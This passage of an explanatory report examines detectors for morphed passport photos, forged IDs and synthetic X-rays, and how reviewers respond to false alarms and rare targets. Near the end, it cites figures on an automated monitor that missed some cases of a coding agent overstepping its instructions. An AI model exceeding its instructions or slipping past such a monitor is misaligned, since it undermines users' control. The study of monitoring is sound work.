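An automated border gate photographs every traveller, so it always has a second photo to compare with the one in the passport. Nearly all travellers are honest, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a gate system that processes 10,000 people a day would wrongly stop about 100 for suspected morphing, in addition to those the face matcher already rejects by mistake.

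Ngan and Grother suggest two ways to limit this. The border agency could make the face matcher slightly less strict, but that might let more impostors through. It could also skip the morph check for passports from countries that take applicants' photos under supervision. The second option seems safer because it removes false alarms where morphs are least likely, but it depends on knowing how each country actually collects its photos.

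A passport office that receives photos online usually has no live photo to compare them with. For renewals it can compare the new photo with earlier ones, but for a first-time applicant it may have only the submitted photo. A morph does the least harm if the office catches it at this stage, but the office has to rely mostly on the less consistent type of detector.

Short videos could improve the comparison at the border. Some gates already record them, and software can give less weight to blurred or badly lit frames. Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna told the May 2026 workshop that a competition for such detectors had produced promising results but that researchers needed more large datasets.

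#### What happens to the morphs that get through

The other checks at a border are unlikely to stop many of the morphs that a detector misses. Ngan showed that face recognition software from five leading developers had become much better at recognising people over seven years, but its resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all. She hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also resist morphs, because both problems involve separating very similar faces.

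People are also poor at spotting morphs. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the workshop about a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of morphs that blended two faces evenly. Teaching them about morphs improved their performance by only 10 percent, and in other studies people with relevant jobs did no better than members of the public. Robertson suggested choosing border staff for their natural ability to recognise unfamiliar faces.

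The study measured how often observers accepted morphs, but the workshop report does not say how often they rejected genuine photos, so the study cannot show whether a detector at a given threshold is better than a person. Even so, a detector that catches 72% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1% would clearly help observers who catch about a third.

Ngan considers the best detectors nearly ready for practical use and suggests running them "behind the scenes" first. An agency would let applications proceed as usual and investigate the flagged ones afterwards. This would not delay honest applicants, and the agency could measure the false-alarm rate on its own photos rather than NIST's. It could not measure the miss rate, because nobody would investigate the morphs that the detector missed.

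### Forged identity documents

Results vary even more for software that checks driving licences and other identity documents. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven such products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, using genuine American IDs and fakes that the department's investigators helped supply. Microblink, one of the companies that took part, reports in *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) that the testing ran from July 2025 to January 2026 and used more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* mentions only Maryland and California.

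Five of the seven products accepted more fakes than the department's minimum standard allowed, and four rejected too many genuine IDs. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives figures for two companies that agreed to be named. Microblink's product missed 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine IDs. Incode's missed 13.79% of the fakes but rejected 0.6% of genuine IDs.

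If 100 of 10,000 documents were fake, Microblink's product would accept about one fake and reject 312 genuine documents. Incode's would accept about 14 fakes and reject 59 genuine documents. A bank opening small accounts might reasonably prefer Incode's result, while an agency that issues passports might prefer Microblink's. Incode might miss far fewer fakes if it set its threshold to reject 3.15% of genuine IDs, as Microblink's product does, so these figures don't show which company has the better technology.

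Another product rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document. An agency that saw only its rejection rate might think it extremely strict. It may have rejected most documents for a reason unrelated to forgery, such as difficulty reading the images. According to Microblink, nearly half of the products did no better than chance.

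The department also tested software that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. Identy's product let through none of the test attacks, which came from three classes, but wrongly rejected 6% of genuine users, above the department's 5% limit. Of the six products that, like Identy's, have the user do something during the check, only two met that limit. A perfect test result doesn't rule out misses, since a product that stops all of, say, 300 attacks could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

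### Synthetic and altered medical images

Recent studies of manipulated medical images have mostly tested radiologists and general-purpose AI models rather than purpose-built detectors. Solaiyappan and Wen's classifiers for tampered CT scans are purpose-built, but they were tested only on scans altered by a familiar tampering program.

In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, 17 radiologists from six countries first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays without knowing the study's purpose (RSNA, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, 2026). The set contained 77 real X-rays and 77 that GPT-4o had generated from scratch (ReachMD, *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study*, 2026). When the researchers asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual, only 7 of the 17 recognised that some images were AI-generated.

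The researchers then revealed this and asked the radiologists to sort the images. They were right 75% of the time (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%), where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from a specialised generator called RoentGen, average accuracy was 70%. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and muscles did better than other radiologists.

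The researchers gave the same task to four AI models. On the GPT-4o images they scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% |

RSNA gives the lowest score as 57%. The two OpenAI models did best on images from an OpenAI model, though GPT-4o missed some of its own images. This would fit the pattern of better results on familiar material, but the study did not test that explanation. Developers have released much stronger models since the study ended in August 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

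Because half of the images were real, 75% accuracy means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate average 25%. A radiologist could reach 75% by missing 40% of the fakes and wrongly doubting 10% of the real images, or by missing 10% of the fakes and wrongly doubting 40% of the real images. The second pattern would cause far more disruption in a hospital where nearly every X-ray is real.

#### Newer image generators

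*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the two error rates separately. Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged 320 real chest X-rays showing disease and 1,280 synthetic ones from newer OpenAI and Google image models. The radiologists knew they were looking for AI-generated images but not how many there were.

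The radiologists missed 55% of the synthetic X-rays and mistook 7.6% of the real ones for synthetic. Their average accuracy across the two groups, 68.7%, is not far from the accuracy in the *Radiology* study, but most of their errors were misses. They judged only about 38% of the images to be synthetic, although 80% were. If they had been more suspicious, they would presumably have caught more of the synthetic X-rays but also misjudged more of the real ones.

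Half of the synthetic images came from a written description alone. For the other half, the model also received a real X-ray of a healthy person and added the disease to it. The radiologists caught 56.1% of the first kind and only 34.0% of the second:

| Image model | From a description alone | From a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48.7% caught | 30.2% caught |
| Google | 63.5% caught | 37.8% caught |

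The second kind is closer to tampering with a patient's scan, since much of the image follows a real person's anatomy. The radiologists agreed about which of these images were fake only slightly more often than chance, so there was probably no obvious sign that all of them could have used. They caught 55.2% of the fake images showing a collapsed lung but only 39.1% of those showing pneumonia.

When a radiologist missed a synthetic image based on a real X-ray, Wang and colleagues showed it again beside a real X-ray of the same disease and asked which was synthetic. The comparison helped, much as a second photo helps people detect morphs. But the radiologists knew that exactly one of the two images was synthetic, so even guessing would have been right half the time. A hospital that receives a single suspicious X-ray doesn't know whether it is synthetic. Comparing it with an earlier X-ray of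 the same patient would be more realistic, but the study did not test this.

### Why the error rates vary so much

The tests used different inputs and thresholds, so the results below are not a ranking. "Familiar" means that developers trained or designed the detector for that kind of manipulation.

| Detector and test | Familiar manipulation? | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-photo morph detectors, 2020 (Ngan and colleagues) | Generally no | Above 88% | 1% |
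| Bologna's detector, 2020 (Ngan and colleagues) | Yes | 5% | 1% |
| Best single-photo morph detectors, 2025 (NIST) | Yes | As low as 0% | 1% |
| Best single-photo morph detectors, 2025 (NIST) | No | Can exceed 60% | Presumably 1% |
| Single-photo morph detector, developers' test, 2026 (*Media Intelligence Platform*) | Unclear | 3.58% | 3.58% |
| A leading two-photo morph detector, 2026 (Biometric Update) | Mixed | About 28% | 1% |
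| secunet's two-photo morph detector (secunet) | Unclear | 18% | About 1% |
| The same detector at a lower threshold (secunet) | Unclear | 6% | About 4% |
| Microblink's document checker (Biometric Update) | Unclear | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode's document checker (Biometric Update) | Unclear | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| Least accurate document checker (Biometric Update) | Unclear | Above 10% | Above 97% |
| Four radiologists, synthetic X-rays (Wang and colleagues) | Not applicable | 55% | 7.6% |

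Miss rates differ most according to whether the detector is familiar with the type of morph. For single-photo detectors, the miss rate can be near zero on familiar morphs and above 60% on unfamiliar ones. Accepting four times as many false alarms reduced secunet's miss rate by far less than this difference. When a detector also has a trusted second photo, its results depend less on the forger's software, but its miss rate is somewhat higher than that of a single-photo detector on familiar morphs.

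Changes in genuine inputs mainly affect false alarms, as NIST's printed and scanned photos showed. SAEgis, the adversarial image detector described earlier, also raised false alarms on clean medical images after being calibrated on everyday pictures. A buyer who saw only its results on everyday pictures would not know about this problem.

Tests that use random corruption or ready-made manipulations can also understate how often deliberate attackers succeed, because attackers can choose what to submit. For a passport office with a single-photo detector, the most relevant figure is the miss rate on morphs made with software unfamiliar to the detector, since the forger chooses the software.

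## What happens to reviewers when most alarms are false?

When manipulated inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Reviewers may begin to ignore the alarms. They may also miss real manipulations because they see so few, which can happen without a detector too. How serious either problem becomes depends largely on alarm precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

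### Calculating alarm precision

Let *b* be the base rate of manipulated inputs, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The numerator is the share of all inputs that are manipulated and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are genuine but flagged anyway.

Suppose a passport office receives one million photos and uses a detector that, like the leading two-photo detector described earlier, catches 72% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column shows the precision if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the detector still caught 72%.

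| Share of photos that are morphs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Precision at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 720 | 9,990 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,200 | 9,900 | 42% | 88% |

Nobody knows the true base rate, so the office cannot tell which row applies to it. Counting alarms does not help much when morphs are very rare, because the detector would raise about 10,000 alarms if there were no morphs and about 10,071 if there were 100, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The office has to investigate the alarms to learn how many are correct.

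Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten improves precision about as much as having ten times as many morphs would. Catching more of the morphs barely improves precision. In the first row, a detector that caught all 100 at a 1% false-alarm rate would still have a precision of only 1%. The last column is optimistic, because an office that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms will also miss more morphs. If the detector caught only 50% at the stricter setting, precision in the first row would be nearly 5%, but 22 more morphs would get through.

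Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them affected by two intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one record in 100,000. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be correct. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than missed intrusions do.

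The problem is worse for rarer events. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* considers testing donated blood for signs of a biological attack. Even on the pessimistic assumption of one attack a year, a test that correctly cleared 99.9% of uninfected donations would raise 13,900 false alarms and 3.7 correct ones annually.

A buyer can easily mistake a 1% false-alarm rate for a 1% chance that any given alarm is false. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of software that looks for harmful drug effects, warns against this confusion. It recommends that developers report precision, the base rate and the expected number of false alerts alongside the share of real problems their software catches.

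### How many alarms can a team investigate?

If the million photos arrive over 250 working days, the office receives 4,000 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags about 40 of them. In the first row of the table, a correct alarm comes only once every three or four days.

The work each alarm creates depends on how far the investigation goes. If doubts remain after a reviewer inspects the photo and compares it with earlier ones, Ngan and Grother suggest rejecting the application and asking for a new photo from a trusted source, or having the applicant come in to be photographed. Some cases may need specialists.

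Suppose investigators can settle three-quarters of the alarms in ten minutes each, and the rest take another 80 minutes each. The average is 30 minutes, so 40 alarms take 20 hours. If each investigator has six hours a day for this work, the office needs four of them to clear 40 alarms in a day.

An office with two investigators can handle 24 alarms a day. Nearly all alarms are false when morphs are rare, so the office would set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most about 24 in 4,000, or 0.6%. If 1 photo in 100 were a morph, though, even the original setting would produce about 68 alarms a day, and the office would need six investigators. An office that sees its alarms rise this way should hire more investigators before it raises the threshold, because many of the extra alarms are correct.

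Travellers have to wait when an automated border gate raises an alarm, so the busiest hour matters more than the daily total. If 1,500 travellers pass through in that hour, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 15 false alarms, which need three officers if each alarm takes ten minutes. Ngan and Grother's procedure for handling alarms includes taking a second, high-quality photo and comparing it with both the gate photo and the passport photo. The two new photos should match each other best. If the passport is fairly new but its photo matches the other two much less well than photos of one person normally match, the passport photo may be a morph.

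Remote enrolment shifts most of the work from reviewers to staffed offices. If a flag simply sends the applicant to an office, nobody has to investigate the photo, and the number of available appointments limits how many flags can be handled. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, 4,000 applications a day would send about 400 honest people to an office. In Ngan and Grother's scenario, these offices are easy to reach, which may not be true for someone who lives far from one or cannot travel.

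### Ignoring alarms because most are false

Axelsson believed that a low share of correct alarms would teach a security officer to ignore all of them, even if she had time to investigate every one. He did not test this, and he left the question of what share of false alarms people would tolerate to future research. He did mention security lore that intruders should defeat an ordinary alarm system in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

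According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms can reduce people's trust in an alarm system, slow their reactions and make them less likely to respond. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. It often begins when developers set the alarm threshold very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

Hospitals provide the best-known examples. Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. Staff who hear too many alarms can develop alarm fatigue, becoming desensitised and responding late, inadequately or not at all. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignored alarms or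 wrongly switched them off. The US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

Other estimates differ greatly. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites studies that counted 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, about one every 90 seconds, but classed only 15.3% as false and 70.8% as valid. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, meaning someone needs to intervene.

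These figures partly measure different things. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* explains that an alarm can be valid, meaning it correctly reports a patient's condition, without requiring any action. For example, when a patient's oxygen level dips briefly and recovers, the nurse who responds to the alarm finds nothing to do. A morph detector could frustrate reviewers in the same way by flagging a photo that an applicant had edited only to hide a blemish.

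A slow response is therefore not always a mistake. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes an earlier study in a newborn intensive care unit. Alarms for low oxygen or a slow heart rate repeated there if the problem had lasted 45 seconds and no nurse had silenced or paused the alarm. Repeat alarms were infrequent, and the researchers concluded that safe monitoring was feasible, though challenging. Nurses may wait a few seconds because they have learned that many alarms resolve themselves, but they risk also waiting when the patient needs help.

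The hospital figures also combine two possible causes of slow responses. Nurses may distrust the alarms, or they may have too many to answer. A passport team with 40 alarms a day and enough investigators would have only the first problem. The hospital evidence is therefore good reason to expect such a team to ignore some alarms, but a poor basis for predicting how many.

Telling people what precision to expect, meaning the share of alarms that are correct, might help. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of software that helps sonar operators find mines, suggests that it does when a detector raises many false alarms. The paper also cites evidence that operators pay particular attention to precision when targets are rare. An investigator who expects one correct alarm in 140 has less reason to conclude after 100 false ones that the detector is broken. But she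 may also decide that the next alarm is not worth checking, so the office needs to explain why she should still check it.

People may not follow a system even when it is nearly perfect. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave Londoners 160 pairs of face photos, of which 10% showed two different people. The participants also saw the output of face recognition software that was right about every pair, and they knew it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier ones. None of them matched its perfect score, and false alarms cannot explain this because the software raised none.

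### Missing targets because they are rare

An investigator who takes every alarm seriously can still fail to recognise a morph. Experiments on visual search suggest that this happens more often when the targets people are looking for are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

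Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 inserted cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

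The two conditions differed in more than the share of cancers. In the second, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but a quiet session without clinic interruptions might also have helped. The researchers could not have run a cleaner comparison, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

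Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Much like a detector with a raised threshold, people therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. There was no clear evidence that professionals were less affected than novices.

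The true effect may be smaller than this average. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include. The effect was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Most people do not get such feedback at work, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect there. An investigator of passport alarms may be an exception, because she learns from nearly every completed investigation that the alarm was false.

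*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports an experiment with 71 professional airport screeners. The screeners found a smaller share of the weapons and bombs, and raised fewer false alarms, when one bag in eight contained a threat than when one in two did. The researchers had told them how common threats would be, but the screeners adjusted further during the session as they experienced how often threats appeared. Advice to stay alert may therefore have little effect on someone who sees every day that almost every photo is genuine.

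Threats in real baggage are far rarer than one in eight. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players detected extremely rare items very poorly. Players have less at stake than security staff, but a laboratory could not easily collect enough data on such rare items.

#### Faces on identity documents

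The evidence is less consistent for comparing faces. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of all pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter when 50% were. In *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs, participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when that kind made up 20% of the total. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two other studies in which the frequency of mismatches did not significantly affect performance.

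These experiments used photos of two different people, not morphs, so their miss rates do not carry over directly to passport alarms. But they suggest that precision affects how well investigators work as well as how much work they have. In the first row of the table above, about one in 140 flagged photos is a morph, which makes morphs slightly rarer than cancers were for the radiologists in the clinic. In the last row, 42% of flagged photos are morphs, close to the 50% share of cancers in the later session, when the radiologists missed far fewer. The same investigator might therefore recognise considerably more of the flagged morphs in the last row's office than in the first's.

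An examiner who looks at photos the detector has passed has an even harder task. In the first row, only about 1 in 35,000 of them is a morph.

#### Finding out which problem a team has

An office can tell the two problems apart by placing known morphs among the flagged photos. Investigators who close those cases without comparing the earlier photos or taking the other required steps are ignoring alarms, while those who take the steps and still accept the morph are failing to recognise it. Fewer false alarms might help with either problem, but requiring people to open every file helps only with ignored alarms.

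Adding known targets can also reduce misses by making targets less rare, as in the retraining experiments described earlier. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar result from Wolfe and colleagues in newly trained airport screeners. The screeners found threats more reliably in a set of images that contained many, and the improvement carried over to the next set, where threats were rare again.

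Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested two versions of this idea with 102 students who were looking for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched two sets of 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T, and one of the sets came with 50 extra images. About half of the students saw the extra images scattered among the ordinary ones, and all of the extra images contained a T. The others saw the extra images in a single block, and half of the images in that block contained a T. After each extra image, the students learned whether it had contained a T and where. Both versions helped them find more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. But later experiments showed that the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled those in the extra images. A passport office that seeded only crude morphs might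 therefore make its investigators better at finding crude morphs but not good ones.

Seeding can add fairly little work. Adding four known morphs to the 40 daily alarms would take about two extra hours and raise the share of morphs among the flagged photos from 0.7% to about 10%. Becker and colleagues list several other plausible remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at.

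Limiting workload matters too. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, and their detection rate fell during a session only when they had to check many images per minute.

### When a mostly wrong detector is worth having

Even at a precision of 0.7%, a flagged photo is about 70 times as likely to be a morph as a photo picked at random. Checking it is worthwhile on average when precision × *L* is greater than *C*, where *C* is the cost of a check and *L* is the loss the check prevents when the photo is a morph.

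Suppose half an hour of an investigator's time costs $30. Checking all 10,071 alarms in the first row of the table would cost about $302,000 and find 72 morphs, or roughly $4,200 per morph. Without the detector, giving all one million photos the same check would cost $30 million and find 100 morphs, or $300,000 per morph. If a passport with a morph caused $50,000 of harm on average, checking the alarms would be worth the cost, but checking every photo would not.

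This calculation favours the detector because it assumes that investigators recognise every morph they check. If they recognised only half, the cost per morph would double to about $8,400. The calculation also leaves out the cost to honest applicants. Counting $20 per investigation for their delay and inconvenience would raise the original $4,200 to about $7,000.

An average can also hide a threshold that is too low. In the earlier example of secunet's detector, when 1 photo in 1,000 was a morph, moving to the lower threshold caused about 250 more false alarms for each additional morph caught. At $30 a check, each of those morphs would cost about $7,500 to find. An office should lower the threshold only as long as finding the next morph costs less than the harm that morph would do, and only if it has the staff to investigate the extra alarms.

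Airports accept many false alarms in explosives screening. *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation* notes that false alarms are less critical than misses because staff generally examine every flagged item again, although the second check takes time and causes delays. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a harder choice in computer security, where acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

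The value of a low-precision detector depends on people checking every alarm, even after months without a correct one. They are more likely to keep doing so if the procedure requires little judgement. For example, when a flag automatically sends an applicant to a staffed office for a new photo, no investigator has to decide whether the alarm deserves attention.

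## How much protection do a detector and a human reviewer give together?

An office can combine a detector and a human reviewer in two main ways. With separate checks, the office rejects every photo the detector flags, and the reviewer examines the rest and can reject any of those too. With confirmation, the reviewer sees only the flagged photos, and the office rejects a photo only if she agrees that it is manipulated. Separate checks stop more manipulated photos, but confirmation wrongly rejects fewer honest applicants and takes far less work.

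### The arithmetic

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passport photos are morphs and that the detector, like the leading two-photo detector described earlier, misses 28% of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With separate checks, the examiner receives the 28 morphs that the detector missed. If she misses 60% of them, 16.8% of all morphs get through (0.28 × 0.60). If she relaxes because the detector raised no alarm and misses 90% of them, 25.2% get through, only slightly less than the 28% that the detector would miss alone.

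With confirmation, nobody looks at those 28 morphs. If the examiner confirms 80% of the 72 flagged morphs, she wrongly clears about 14 more, and 42.4% of all morphs get through.

To compare the effect on honest applicants, suppose also that the examiner wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine photos that the detector passed, or 1% if she has relaxed, and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms:

| Arrangement | Morphs accepted, of 100 | Genuine photos rejected, of 9,900 | Photos the examiner looks at |
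|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, every flag rejected | 28 | 99 | 0 |
| Separate checks, attentive examiner | 16.8 | 589 | 9,829 |
| Separate checks, relaxed examiner | 25.2 | 197 | 9,829 |
| Confirmation | 42.4 | 10 | 171 |
| Attentive examiner sees everything and can clear flags | 31.2 | 500 | 10,000 |

Confirmation lets through more morphs than the detector alone because the examiner can release flagged photos but cannot flag others. In the last row, she looks at all 10,000 photos, yet slightly more morphs get through than if the office had rejected every flagged photo, because she catches about 11 morphs that the detector missed but clears about 14 that it flagged. An office that lets people overrule alarms therefore has much to gain from helping them judge flagged photos correctly.

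### Errors that both checks share

Multiplying 28% by 60% gives the share of morphs that get past both checks only if 60% is the examiner's miss rate on the morphs the detector passed. Her miss rate on all morphs is usually lower, because a morph that is hard for software is often hard for a person too.

Suppose half of the morphs are crude and half are good. The detector misses 6% of the crude ones and 50% of the good ones, an average of 28%. The examiner misses 30% and 90%, an average of 60%. Both miss 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8% of the crude morphs and 0.50 × 0.90 = 45% of the good ones, so 23.4% of all morphs get through. Multiplying the two averages would give only 16.8%. The examiner is as attentive as before, but she misses 84% of the morphs that reach her because most of those that get past the detector are good ones.

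Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, provide data on this effect. They collected 200 real photos of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators imitate each one. They then asked 136 members of the public and four general-purpose AI models to tell real from fake. People missed about 35% of the fakes and the average model missed about 56%, so about 20% would get past both a person and a model if their errors were independent.

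But people and models struggled with the same generators. People caught 93% of the fakes from the easiest generator and 48.5% from the hardest, while the models caught 98% and 6%. Multiplying the two miss rates for each generator and then averaging gives about 26% of fakes missed by both. Even that estimate holds only if people and models err independently on fakes from the same generator.

A second model would probably add less protection than a person. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes; if their errors had been independent, all four would have missed only about 10%. Two models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, while people's results correlated with a model's at 0.26 to 0.34. But the people rejected 36% of the real photos, and the models rejected none. An insurer that let reviewers like these block claims would refuse more than a third of its honest claimants.

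*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model's answers with people's on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The questions come from tasks on which AI models often fail. The model was wrong on 34.7% of them, and the most common answer among three people was wrong on 37.5%. The published accuracies imply that both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions, compared with 13.0% if their errors had been independent.

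The overlap between human and model errors was larger when people could see the model's suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, but people who saw up to three candidate answers from the model were right only 20.6% of the time. At that rate, the person and the model would both be wrong on 27.6% of all questions. People with suggestions did better where the model was right, so their overall accuracy was nearly the same as that of people working alone. An office that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were correcting fewer of the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the difference.

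Two checks can tend to miss the same cases even when their false alarms are unrelated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two AI-text detectors. On 1.77 million human-written pages, both wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. But their misses on AI-written text were moderately correlated (r = 0.27 on one test set). A buyer who finds that two detectors raise different false alarms should therefore not assume that they miss different manipulations.

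The best remedy is to measure directly how often the detector and the reviewer miss the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI, and it proposes auditing clinicians and models on the same cases. A passport office could do this by submitting known morphed photos and counting how many get past both the detector and the examiner.

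### When the detector raises no alarm

A reviewer who could recognise a manipulated photo may search it less carefully if software has already cleared it. To measure this effect, researchers need to show people the same cases with and without the software's result. Otherwise, reviewers might have a high miss rate only because the software had already caught the easier cases.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes such a comparison by Alberdi and colleagues, in which one group read mammograms with a detection aid and another read them without it. On cancers that the aid missed, the unaided group was right 46% of the time and the aided group 21%, which gives miss rates of 54% and 79%. Reviewers with those miss rates, working behind a detector that misses 28% of manipulated inputs, would let through about 15%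 and 22% of all manipulated inputs.

Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect in their pilot study. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results. For four X-rays that showed a cancer, the invented result was "Normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the results. Four cancers and five readers are too few for a precise estimate, and the session without AI always came first.

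The word "Normal" may mislead people more than the absence of an alarm. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this in four experiments with 152 people who were not medical experts. The participants searched mammograms for cancers, which appeared in 10% of the images, and a simulated aid flagged two-thirds of the cancers. Unflagged images carried no message in two of the experiments, and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two. Participants relied on the aid more, and missed more cancers overall, when every image carried a message.

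The result is not entirely consistent. In one of the experiments without such messages, participants missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, and they had no group that worked without the aid. Still, an office can easily avoid displaying "no manipulation found" beside a photo, with little loss.

Searching before they learn the detector's result may also help reviewers. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people who searched an image before seeing the aid's marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks immediately, without raising more false alarms. But she describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of an image when they knew that an aid would follow. According to *Current Available Computer-Aided Detection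 Catches Cancer but Requires a Human Operator*, Du-Crow and colleagues found that an aid helped people find the targets it detected and apparently made no significant difference to the targets it missed, so people who searched less did not necessarily miss more.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors programmers catch after automated checks have found nothing wrong. In the experiment, 36 programmers worked with an AI agent that wrote short functions, some of which contained a planted defect that the checks did not detect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their miss rate of 61% is close to the 60% in the passport example. However, no group worked without automated checks,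 so it is unclear whether the passing result made the programmers less careful.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. An automated substitute for their approval missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, and its false-alarm rate was 0.4%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic does not report what share of such cases users catch, so these figures do not show whether the substitute is safer than human approval.

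### Keeping ordinary review for unflagged cases

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated both kinds of arrangement for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the programme's benefits if they overpay or underpay by 6% or more of the total. Many states could avoid paying by having experienced staff check cases before payment.

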